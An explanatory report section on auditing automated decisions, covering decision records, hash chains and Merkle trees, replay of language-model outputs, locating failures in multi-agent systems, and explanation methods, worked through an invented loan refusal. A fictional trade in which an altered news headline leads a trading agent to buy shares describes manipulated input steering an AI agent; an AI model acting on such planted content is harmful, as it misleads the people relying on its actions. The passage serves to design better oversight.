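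Some of the evidence about a decision dates from months before it. Ojewale and colleagues set out what to record at each stage of a language model's life. Their example is NoteAssist, an invented assistant that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for doctors, who are supposed to check and edit every draft. Several months after its launch, a hospital group's safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, many in cases where the doctor had used NoteAssist. The office wants to know whether the software left out recommendations or doctors relied too much on its standard plans.

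The developer of the underlying model starts the trail by recording its data sources, training runs, test results and release decision. When the vendor of NoteAssist selects that model, it records the exact version, the licence, the intended uses and the person responsible. When the vendor then trains the model further on medical notes, it records which notes it used, who approved their use, how often test drafts omitted follow-up actions, and who declared the product ready.

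The hospital group's own entries begin with deployment. They show which version went live in which unit, which prompt templates were active, whether doctors had to review drafts, and who could change the settings. Once the assistant is in use, staff add the results of regular checks, any updates, and any complaints and how they handled them.

With these entries, the safety office could see whether the delays began before or after a change to the templates, and whether they occurred during the first small trial or after wider release. It would still have to read patients' charts, because the entries show the order of events but do not prove that one caused another.

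Ojewale and colleagues argue that human decisions, which they divide into approvals, waivers and attestations, belong in the same trail as technical events. A waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, the rationale, the systems covered, any conditions and the supporting documents. If a waiver had let the bank run its scoring system for three months without the usual accuracy test, a reviewer who found the waiver would look at refusals from those months differently.

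Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source program that logs training, deployment and approvals together, to show that such an audit trail is feasible. They have not yet studied how developers, auditors or regulators would use one in practice.

### The loan refusal, field by field

With invented dates and names, the record of the loan refusal might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
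|---|---|---|
| Decision | Application 2071 for a consumer loan, received 2 March 2026 | Bank's application system |
| Income | 30 thousand | Payslips uploaded on 2 March |
| Debt ratio | 45 percent | Loan statements dated 28 February |
| Missed payments | 2 | Not logged |
| Model and configuration | Version 3.2; base 500; weights +4, −3 and −40; threshold 450 | Provider's release record |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | None, because the system is a fixed formula | Not applicable |
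| Output | Score 405, recommendation to refuse, 3 March, 10:02 | Provider's server log |
| Human action | Officer 118 opened the file at 10:15 and confirmed the refusal at 10:24 | Bank's case system |
| Reason | Two missed payments and a high debt ratio; no grounds to depart from the recommendation | Officer's note, 3 March, 10:24 |
| Approval of the system | Head of credit risk approved version 3.2 for consumer loans on 12 January | Bank's approval register, with a link to the test report |
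| Notice to the applicant | Reasons and instructions for requesting a review, sent 4 March | Bank's letter archive |

An outsider can recalculate the score from these entries, confirm that 405 was below the threshold, and see that the officer had the file open for nine minutes. That does not prove that the officer examined the case carefully, but nine seconds would have been good evidence that she did not.

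*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that many logs hold enough data to rerun a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. The approval entry helps reviewers make that judgment. For example, if the test report covered only employees and the applicant is self-employed, the bank had no evidence that the model worked for people like her, even if the arithmetic was correct.

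### Measuring how much of a decision leads back to evidence

The record above has a gap, because nobody logged where the two missed payments came from. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, offers a way to measure such gaps. The measure, evidence traceability, is the share of the factors in a decision that a documented chain links to evidence:

Evidence traceability = factors with a documented link to evidence ÷ all factors that influenced the decision

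The evidence is a sensor reading for a robot and, for the loan, a document or data feed that someone outside the bank could check. Of the three factors in the loan decision, the income and the debt ratio have logged sources and the missed payments do not, so the value is 2/3.

Temel adds a partial version for incomplete chains. It divides the number of documented steps for each factor by the maximum number, then averages the results across factors. In a bank's credit decision, for example, a full chain might have three steps: the score, the bank's customer file and the original document. For the missed payments, the log shows that the number came from the customer file but not which credit report it was based on, so two of the three steps are documented. If the other two factors are fully documented, the partial value is (1 + 1 + 2/3) ÷ 3, or about 0.89.

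Neither number shows how much the gap matters, because every factor counts equally in both. The missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 80 points. If she had missed none, her score would have been 485 and the system would have recommended approval. If she had missed one, her score would have been 445, still too low for approval. An error in the only input that an assessor cannot check could therefore have changed the recommendation.

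The measure also depends on a complete list of factors, so poor logging can make a decision look more traceable than it was. If a note about the applicant's employer swayed the officer and nobody logged it, the true value is 2/4, but an assessor working only from the log would calculate 2/3.

Temel reports an average evidence traceability of 98.6 percent over 500 decisions by a simulated warehouse robot. The simulation included failures at set rates, such as a 3 percent chance that a link to evidence would be corrupted. The result shows how Temel's design performs under those failures, but it provides little evidence of how often a bank's staff forget to log a source.

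### What existing records leave out

Ren and colleagues reviewed research on trading agents, which are language models that analyse markets and place orders, and coded what each study recorded. They looked for ten signals, which they illustrate with a fictional trade. An altered headline falsely reports an upgrade for the chipmaker Nvidia, and an agent stores a positive view of the company. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders 1,000 more on day 5. On day 9 a loss prompts a review. The signals appear below from most to least often recorded.

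| Signal | What a reviewer learns from it | In the fictional trade |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's stated reason and certainty | The upgrade suggests a rise; 90 percent confident |
| Time-stamped inputs | Which information the decision used, and whether it was available then | The headline, its feed and its arrival time |
| Model version and configuration | Which model, prompt and settings were running | The versions behind both orders |
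| Messages between agents | Which agent passed on which belief or task | The analyst agent's message to the trading agent |
| Evaluation over time | Whether confidence and performance held up | Earlier calls at 90 percent confidence were right 60 percent of the time |
| State and memory | When a belief entered memory and which decisions used it | The positive view, stored on day 1 and used on days 3 and 5 |
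| Order linked to intent | The rationale and authorisation behind an order | The day 5 order and the check against the agent's trading limit |
| Human intervention | Who approved, overrode or escalated an order, and why | The approval that released the day 5 order |
| External records | What sources outside the agent's control show | The broker's statement lists 2,800 shares, while the agent's own book lists 3,000 |
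| Identical-input replay | Whether the same inputs lead to the same decision again | The day 5 decision, run again with and without the headline |

Ren and colleagues consider five items essential for reconstructing a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the model's version and configuration, the link between each order and the intent behind it, and any human intervention. No study they reviewed recorded more than three. One that recorded three was Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models traded real money. It kept the inputs, the models' stated reasons and the link between orders and intent, but did not meet the standard for model versions or human intervention.

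These results are provisional because one person did the coding, often from summaries rather than full papers, and trading firms may keep records that no researcher has described. Still, the pattern is plausible, because an agent's stated reasoning is already text that anyone can save, while linking an order to an approval means connecting separate systems. The bank can ignore the signals for memory and messages between agents, since its loan formula has neither, but it needs all five essential signals in some form.

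In September, Chernov (2026, *Brain API*) tested whether a purpose-built record does better than an ordinary log. Brain API is software that chooses between ways of carrying out a request. It saves a "decision artifact" listing the options, the policies that ruled any of them out, and the reason for the choice. Chernov compared this with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects proposed changes to a computer cluster one at a time. He checked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

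The artifact contained answers to all six questions, but the admission log contained answers to only two. Both showed whether the controller or Brain API had admitted the request and why it had rejected an option. Only the artifact showed which option was chosen, what the alternatives were, whether any of them complied with the policies, and whether an auditor could derive the decision again from the record.

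Chernov designed the artifact, chose the questions and ran the test, which covered only ten decisions. An admission controller evaluates one proposal at a time, so its log was bound to lack the information needed to answer the questions about alternatives. Deriving the decision again was also a fairly easy test. It involved selecting the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy checks, using the rankings and check results stored in the artifact, so it would not detect an error in those results. The artifact left out some of what Chernov's own definition requires, including the circumstances at the time of the decision.

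The test shows why a record should include the alternatives. A job applicant who misses a shortlist of five can learn little from her own score unless an auditor can also see the scores of the applicants ranked above her. For the loan, the bank might record whether the officer considered lending a smaller amount.

A decision record may have every required field and still contain nothing useful. Brandes made 164 versions of three artificial decision records, each with one fault. An automatic check against the required format caught every version with a missing compulsory field but none of the others. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the way to challenge the decision were all blank. Brandes also examined 25 explanations that online platforms had given for removing or restricting content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule.

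Checking a record's format can't detect a false entry either. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues that asked 100 practitioners how record-keeping had changed their organisations. Most of those who reported a change called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified entries. A loan officer who knows that auditors count empty reason fields may start pasting the same sentence into every case. Having someone read a sample of the reasons would help the bank more than adding another compulsory field.

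### When the provider holds the evidence

The bank has to explain the refusal, but two of the entries in its record come from the provider. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes this as a common problem. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log what they send and receive, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing of the output. Several suppliers may each hold part of this information, and they may update a hosted model between the decision and the complaint.

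In the loan example, the bank's own log might contain only the three inputs and the score of 405. If the provider has since changed the formula, rerunning the inputs could give a different score, and the bank could not tell whether the original score was a mistake. The applicant has no contract with the provider, so in practice she depends on what the bank can get.

The bank can best solve this before it buys the system, when it can still choose another supplier. The contract can require the provider to send a version number with every score, announce changes in advance and let the bank's auditors inspect the relevant logs in confidence. It should also require the provider to keep its logs for as long as the bank may face disputes, which can be much longer than the six-month minimum in the AI Act. A clause requiring the provider to hand over the records would protect the bank if the provider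 closed down or the bank changed supplier.

Access to both sets of logs is of limited use if nobody can match their entries. Ojewale and colleagues recommend shared identifiers for each model, dataset and deployment. The provider's entry for the release of version 3.2 and the bank's entry for application 2071 would carry the same model identifier, so an auditor could put them on one timeline. A provider that wants to keep its logs private can issue a signed pointer, which identifies a log entry and gives a few harmless details, such as the version. The auditor can later ask for that entry and verify that it is the right one. The bank still needs the contract, because a pointer doesn't help if the provider has deleted the entry or refuses to produce it.

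Solozobov's format also has a section for the boundaries between systems. It records which other systems contributed to a decision, how their outputs entered it and what happens if a connection fails. No source in Solozobov's literature review had proposed this as a separate requirement. This section could help the bank trace the missing source in the loan record. If the connection to the credit agency had failed that morning, the software might have used an old value from the customer file, and the bank would need the boundary record to find that out.

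### Privacy and cost

Much of the detail that makes a record useful to an auditor also makes it sensitive. The loan record reveals the applicant's income and debts, and a hospital's record would reveal a patient's illnesses. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to prefer metadata to full text, remove sensitive details where possible and record who views the logs. They also warn that detailed logs can be used to monitor employees. The times at which officer 118 opened and closed the file are evidence about the refusal, but her manager could also use them to rank staff by speed.

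Solozobov suggests storing a hash of each personal input (a fixed-length code calculated from the data) instead of the input itself. A reviewer who already has the payslip can then confirm that the bank used the same figure. But if the clerk typed 13 instead of 30, the reviewer would learn only that the figures differ, not what the clerk entered. A plain hash also gives little protection to a value as easy to guess as an income, since anyone with the log could calculate the codes for all plausible incomes and compare them. It would be better to keep the values in a restricted file and put only a reference and a code in the general log.

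Data minimisation is a weaker argument against records than it may seem, because an organisation that has to answer complaints needs the evidence, and deleting the inputs early could harm the applicant whose privacy the rule protects. Once the period for complaints and supervision has passed, it would be reasonable to delete the record and hard to justify keeping it indefinitely in case it becomes useful.

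The cost of storage depends mostly on how often a system makes decisions. Temel estimates that a robot making ten decisions a second would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of records a day. Storing six months of records for 100,000 robots would take more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes), although Temel expects compression to reduce this to 2 to 5 petabytes. Loan decisions need much less storage. At 5 kilobytes per decision, the top of Temel's range for one robot decision, a bank with a million applications a year would need about 5 gigabytes. Long prompts and retrieved documents would add to this, but storage costs are not a good reason to keep incomplete records of individual loans.

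When a system makes very many decisions, both Temel and Solozobov propose keeping less detail about the routine ones. Temel would keep everything for 24 hours, then keep full records of flagged decisions and only summaries of the rest. Solozobov would match the detail to the risk, and the lightest records could omit the inputs. This suits a warehouse robot, whose accidents people usually notice at once, but it works poorly for lending, because a wrongful refusal looks routine until the applicant complains, perhaps a year later.

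An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's system treats two groups of applicants differently has to compare the people it refused with those it approved, so she needs the same fields for both. The bank should therefore keep full records of approvals as well as refusals, even though successful applicants rarely complain.

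## Showing that records are intact and that decisions can be reproduced

Even a complete decision record is weak evidence if someone could have changed it unnoticed. The organisation that keeps the record is often a party to the dispute and usually controls the computer that stores it. An auditor therefore wants proof that the record is intact. She can then rerun the decision to see whether the record accounts for the output and, if the outcome was wrong, look for the step where the error began.

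### Hashes and hash chains

Hashes, the codes that can stand in for personal inputs in a log, can also reveal changes to a record. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes for an input of any length. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the bank hashes the record of application 2071 on 3 March, and someone later changes the time at which the officer opened the file from 10:15 to 10:05, a new hash of the record will not match the original.

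Storing each hash beside its record gives little protection, because whoever edits the record can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by feeding each hash into the next:

h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, record(i) is entry number i in the log, and h(i) is that entry's hash. Suppose the officer's confirmation is entry 5,000. If someone edits it, h(5,000) changes and no longer matches the value used to compute h(5,001). If they recalculate h(5,001) to fit, the mismatch moves to entry 5,002. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every hash from entry 5,000 to the end of the log.

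*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that keeps such a chain for AI-assisted work. The chain has six types of entry: source documents, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs. Each entry lists the earlier entries it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a decision back to its source documents. Like Solozobov's format, the library can store a hash in place of confidential material.

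The chain adds little computing time. Nakrani measured 22.42 microseconds to record an entry, against 0.24 microseconds to add it to a plain list. That is 93 times as long, but a model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to produce an output. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry, and the check detected the change every time. The mathematics of the chain guarantees most of these detections, so the trials mainly show that the code works as intended.

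AuditWeave cannot, on its own, detect tampering by someone who controls the storage and recalculates the whole chain, and the trials did not test this case. At the recording speed Nakrani measured for long logs, rebuilding 100,000 entries would take about four seconds.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The bank can close this gap by regularly sending the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as a timestamping service, an auditor or a regulator. The outsider keeps only the 32-byte hash and the date, which reveal nothing about any applicant. If the bank sends a hash every midnight and an administrator rewrites the refusal in June, the recalculated chain's hash for the night of 3 March will not match the outsider's copy.

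Lodging the hash with an outsider also makes it possible to detect that the end of the log has been deleted. The shortened chain is still consistent, so checking it alone would not reveal the deletion, but it no longer contains the entry whose hash the outsider received.

An administrator could change an entry undetected until the bank lodges the next hash outside. The officer confirmed the refusal at 10:24, so if the bank lodged hashes at midnight, the administrator would have more than 13 hours to change that record. Lodging a hash every hour would reduce this to less than an hour. Nakrani leaves outside lodging to future work, so a bank that used AuditWeave as described would have to arrange it separately.

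### Merkle trees

A hash chain suits an auditor who may read the whole log. But an applicant who wants to confirm that her record is the one the bank logged in March would need every entry between hers and the lodged hash, and most of those concern other people. A Merkle tree lets her check her record without those entries.

To build a Merkle tree, the bank hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash, the root, remains. It deposits the root with the outsider. If the log holds four records, A, B, C and D, and C is the applicant's, the bank gives her an inclusion proof consisting of the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. She hashes her own record, hashes the result together with the hash of D, and hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B. If the result matches the deposited root, her record was in the log when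 the bank deposited the root.

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so the proof stays short. A log of 1,048,576 records (2 to the power of 20) has 20 levels of pairing. The proof contains one 32-byte hash from each level, or 640 bytes in total. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof.

One of the 20 hashes comes directly from another applicant's record. The bank should add a random value to each record before hashing it, so that the recipient cannot work out that applicant's details by guessing.

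### False and missing entries

Hashing protects an entry only once it has been hashed. If a clerk types an income of 13 instead of 30, the hash chain will preserve the 13. It will also preserve false entries made by software. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed logs of AI agents working on simulated financial tasks and found two such problems. For Anthropic's models, the logs recorded a temperature of zero, although the program had never sent that setting, which controls how varied a model's answers are. And when the program could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it recorded a default such as "investigate", which nobody could later distinguish from a real answer.

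A hash chain also cannot reveal a decision that nobody logged. An auditor can check for missing decisions by using gap-free numbering. The bank's application system gives every application the next number on arrival, before anyone knows the outcome, and the auditor checks that each number leads to a decision, a withdrawal or an open case. If the log contains applications 2070 and 2072 but not 2071, the bank must explain the gap. The numbers must come from outside the decision log, because a log that numbers its own entries shows no gap when staff bypass it. Even then, the check misses an applicant whom a branch employee turned away without opening a file.

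The auditor can find some of these cases by comparing the log with other organisations' records. A credit agency, for example, has its own list of the bank's enquiries. An enquiry with no matching application in the log suggests a missing record. The bank also failed to log where the applicant's two missed payments came from, which the agency's copy of what it sent could show.

Outside records can expose false entries as well. In Ren and colleagues' fictional share trade, the agent's log contains an altered headline about Nvidia, but the news provider's own feed does not. A hash chain would show only that nobody had changed the log since the headline arrived. Ren and colleagues therefore want at least one source of evidence outside the agent's control for every stage the agent touches.

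### Why a formula repeats and a language model may not

Replay tests whether the recorded inputs and configuration produce the recorded output. An auditor who enters the applicant's details into the loan formula will get 405 every time. If the log showed 425, she would know that a recorded input, the recorded version or the recorded score was wrong.

Language models are less predictable. They write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

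In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at that setting and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

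The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order of additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, and no record of her own request would show this.

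Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the change slowed processing. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *GYROval* (2026) puts the loss of capacity from such settings at roughly a third and reports that commercial services accessed over the internet do not guarantee identical results. It quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

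Later studies found that repeatability varies widely between models. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs for each combination of model, task and setting. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 12.5 percent of runs.

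Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work better. Their evidence is thin, because five models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the software that runs them. The model that Thinking Machines Lab made fully repeatable was almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B. A bank that wants to reproduce outputs exactly should therefore ask how its provider runs the model as well as which model it is.

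### Whether the decision repeats

Different wording in a replay matters little if the recommendation stays the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly affects token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model must recommend either "approve" or "refuse", replay is therefore most likely to fail to reproduce the recommendation when the two are almost equally probable. These borderline cases are also among those that applicants have most reason to dispute.

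Checking only whether a system repeats its decision can miss differences in how it reached that decision. Khatchadourian examined 2,557 runs of agents that could call tools, such as a sanctions check or a customer lookup. Across the 11 combinations of model and task, the share of cases in which all runs gave the same decision ranged from 64 to 100 percent. On the data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run for 84 percent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26 percent. In one case involving a negative trade price, all three runs ended in a decision to quarantine the record, but only the first run also called the tool for alerting a human.

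These percentages depend on how many times each case is run. If a system gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, three runs will all agree about 73 percent of the time, but eight runs will all agree only about 43 percent. Khatchadourian ran some models three times per case and others eight times, so their scores are not directly comparable.

When a decision is disputed, the auditor can use the variation between repeated runs as evidence. Suppose a language model recommended refusing a loan, and she runs the same application 100 times. If the model recommends refusal 99 times, the original output was typical of the system. If it does so only 55 times, the applicant's result depended largely on chance. That is a reason to reconsider the refusal, even though no single replay proves the record wrong.

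### Replay after the system has changed

Replay also requires the original system to still exist. If the provider has updated or withdrawn a hosted model, a recorded version number helps only if the provider kept that version. Faults in the surrounding software can also prevent an exact replay. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a fault, reported by Anthropic in September 2025, in the software that picks tokens for Claude. It caused random anomalies in the output at certain batch sizes. After the repair, replaying an affected decision could give a different result even with the same model and prompt.

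Retrieved data can also make a decision harder to reproduce. If the software looks up the bank's lending policy in June, it may find a newer text than it found in March. Even if the documents haven't changed, a search tool may return them in a different order, which can alter the model's answer. Khatchadourian and Franco fixed the order with explicit sorting rules and logged the version of the document collection and the source of each extract, so that they could repeat a run after the documents had changed.

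The auditor therefore has to decide what she wants to learn. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives stored responses. The controlled replay tests whether the March evidence leads to the March decision. A live rerun shows what the system would do with today's data. That may help an applicant whose credit file has since been corrected, but it reveals little about the original refusal. A controlled replay can fail if the agent makes a query it did not make the first time, because no stored response exists. The auditor needs a rule for such cases before she starts.

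A successful replay does not show that the decision was right. If the applicant had missed only one payment, a replay with two entered would still produce 405.

### How many decisions to replay

An auditor who cannot replay every decision can replay a random sample. If a share p of all decisions would fail to match their records, the chance of finding no mismatch in 300 random replays is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1 percent, this is about 4.9 percent, so an auditor who finds no mismatch can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of replays, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 replays with no mismatch.

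The same calculation shows how little 16 identical runs prove. They are compatible with a mismatch rate of up to about 17 percent.

At a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a limit of 1 percent still allows for almost 1,000 mismatches. The limit also applies only to the decisions as a whole. If 2 percent of applicants are self-employed, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them, and six clean replays cannot rule out a mismatch rate of 39 percent in that group. An auditor concerned about self-employed applicants should draw a separate sample of their cases.

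The result also depends on how she draws the sample. She needs a complete list of decisions to choose from, so the completeness checks come first. The bank should submit its Merkle root before she announces her selection, so that it cannot correct the chosen records before she checks them. She should also decide in advance what counts as a mismatch, for example a different recommendation but not different wording.

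### Finding where a failure began

If the loan formula produces a wrong score, there are only a few inputs and settings to check. The search is much harder when several language model agents pass work to one another, because an early mistake may become visible only many steps later, in another agent's output.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a benchmark for this problem, from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, three experts marked the agent responsible and its decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their initial answers.

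Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of using a language model, GPT-4o, to find the error in each log. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The table gives GPT-4o's average accuracy across the benchmark's two types of system, with and without access to the task's correct answer.

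| Method | Found the responsible agent | Found the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results, 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step, come from different methods. When the model read the whole log, it was better at identifying the responsible agent but found the step less often than random guessing would. Finding the agent is also easier than finding the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an answer can name the right agent but pick the wrong one of its many steps.

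Newer methods do considerably better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, work backwards from the visible failure, tracing which steps used the output of earlier ones. They mark where an error entered, spread or was corrected, select up to four suspect steps, and use a model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Without access to the correct answers, the method found the decisive step in 50.0 percent of failures in automatically designed systems and 32.8 percent in a hand-built one. The best of the original methods reached 16.6 and 8.8 percent under the same condition. Both studies used GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the method rather than a stronger model.

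Long logs remain difficult and expensive to search. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, give the model details only of steps connected to the final result, for example by a handover between agents or a recurring figure. They tested the method on Who&When and on a second set of logs averaging 156 steps. With two models, it beat the most accurate rival method by only 1.84 to 3.26 percent, but it processed 66 to 90 percent less text.

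Very high accuracy figures may come from tests on artificial errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to rank the steps in a log by how likely each was to contain the decisive error. It picked the right step in 90.9 percent of cases where researchers had planted the error, but in only 27.1 and 37.5 percent of cases in two collections of natural failures. In the second collection, the right step was among its top three in 77.8 percent of cases. These logs averaged about nine steps, so random selection would have achieved this about 35 percent of the time. An auditor could use such a ranking to decide which steps to read first, but not as an audit finding.

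Better records also help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that the Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. They judge that in at least 21 percent of the cases, developers could not reliably locate the error from such logs. In their own collection of 220 failures, a method given only outputs found the decisive step 17 percent of the time. Adding inputs and system details raised this to 30.3 percent, and also allowing the method to rerun the system from a suspected step raised it to 33.3 percent.

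The answer also depends on how one defines the origin of a failure. Suppose a clerk mistypes an applicant's income and the loan officer, whose job includes checking it against the payslip, misses the mistake. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is the clerk's, because it came first. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to the officer, because the bank could still have recovered until her check failed. An auditor who reports where a failure began should therefore state the definition used, especially if the bank may discipline someone as a result.

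## How explanations are produced and checked against the system

Replay can confirm that the applicant's details lead to a score of 405, but it does not show why the score is so low. The bank needs another method to explain the score to her. Several are in common use, and they can give different reasons for the same refusal, so an auditor also has to check whether an explanation is faithful to the system.

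### Dividing the score among the inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. The best-known attributions are Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and the model's output is the winnings. A method called SHAP has made this approach popular since 2017.

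For a formula that simply adds up its inputs, each share is the input's weight (w) times the difference between the applicant's value (x) and the average:

Share = w × (x − average)

| Input | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 × (30 − 40) | −40 |
| Debt ratio | −3 × (45 − 30) | −45 |
| Missed payments | −40 × (2 − 0.5) | −60 |

The shares add up to −145, which is exactly the difference between the applicant's score of 405 and the average applicant's 550.

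The calculation is harder when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the formula also took 30 points off anyone with a debt ratio above 40 and at least two missed payments. The applicant's score would fall to 375, and neither input alone would account for the extra loss. Shapley's method starts with the average applicant, switches to the real applicant's values one at a time, and records the change in score at each step. The 30-point loss appears when the second of these two inputs is switched. Averaging over every possible order attributes 15 points of the loss to each input.

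Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for the share of input j:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j. The set has |S| inputs, and v(S) is the output expected from knowing only those inputs. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j, and the second is the change in the expected output when j is added to S.

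The "expected output" can mean two things. The table above replaces unknown inputs with the averages for all applicants, while Popoola and Sheppard's definition uses the average among people who share the known values. Suppose applicants with a debt ratio of 45 have missed 1.5 payments on average, applicants with two missed payments have an average debt ratio of 34, and income is unrelated to either. Learning the applicant's debt ratio lowers her expected score by 85 points, 45 directly and 40 because it suggests missed payments. Averaged over all orders, the debt ratio now has a share of −59 and the missed payments −46. The main reason for her low score has changed to her debt ratio, although the formula and her details are the same. Under this definition, an input that the formula doesn't use can also receive a share if it is correlated with one that the formula does use.

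Calculating exact Shapley values requires considering every possible set of inputs. Three inputs form eight sets, but 30 form more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, warn that estimates can be less faithful than exact values. A bank that reports Shapley values should therefore record how it calculated them and whom it compared the applicant with.

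### Changes that would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have produced a different output. The applicant was 45 points short of the threshold, so dividing 45 by an input's weight gives the change she needed in that input. Her income would have had to be 11.25 thousand higher, at 41.25 thousand, or her debt ratio 15 points lower, at 30. For missed payments, the division gives 1.125. One fewer missed payment would still have left her short, at 445, so she would have needed to have no missed payments.

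These figures measure something different from the attributions. A clean record would have added 80 points, but the missed payments had a share of only −60 because the attribution compares her with an average applicant, who has missed half a payment.

Changes can also be combined. With one missed payment and an income of 31.25, she would have scored exactly 450. Whether this is a smaller change than lowering her debt ratio to 30 depends on the measure. It alters two inputs instead of one, but someone might reasonably consider earning an extra 1.25 thousand and making one more payment on time a smaller change than cutting debt by a third.

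Most models are too complicated for this kind of division, so software has to search for a change that works. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes how one version of the search tool DiCE does this. It replaces a randomly chosen input with the value from another person's record and runs the model again. If changing one input does not work, it tries two at once, then three. It stops at the first success, so a different random start can produce a different explanation.

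### Local approximations and reason codes

LIME, another widely used method, approximates a complicated model near a single case. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. For the loan formula, it should recover the weights of 4, −3 and −40.

The approximation can mislead anyone who applies it far from the applicant's own figures. Suppose the bank's system gave no extra points for income above 35. Near the applicant's income of 30, each extra thousand would still add 4 points, so by LIME's formula an income of 41.25 would be enough, but no income would have raised her score above 425. If the copies covered a wider range of incomes, LIME would find a weight between 0 and 4, which would be wrong at every income. The copies are also random, so two runs can give different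 weights for the same application.

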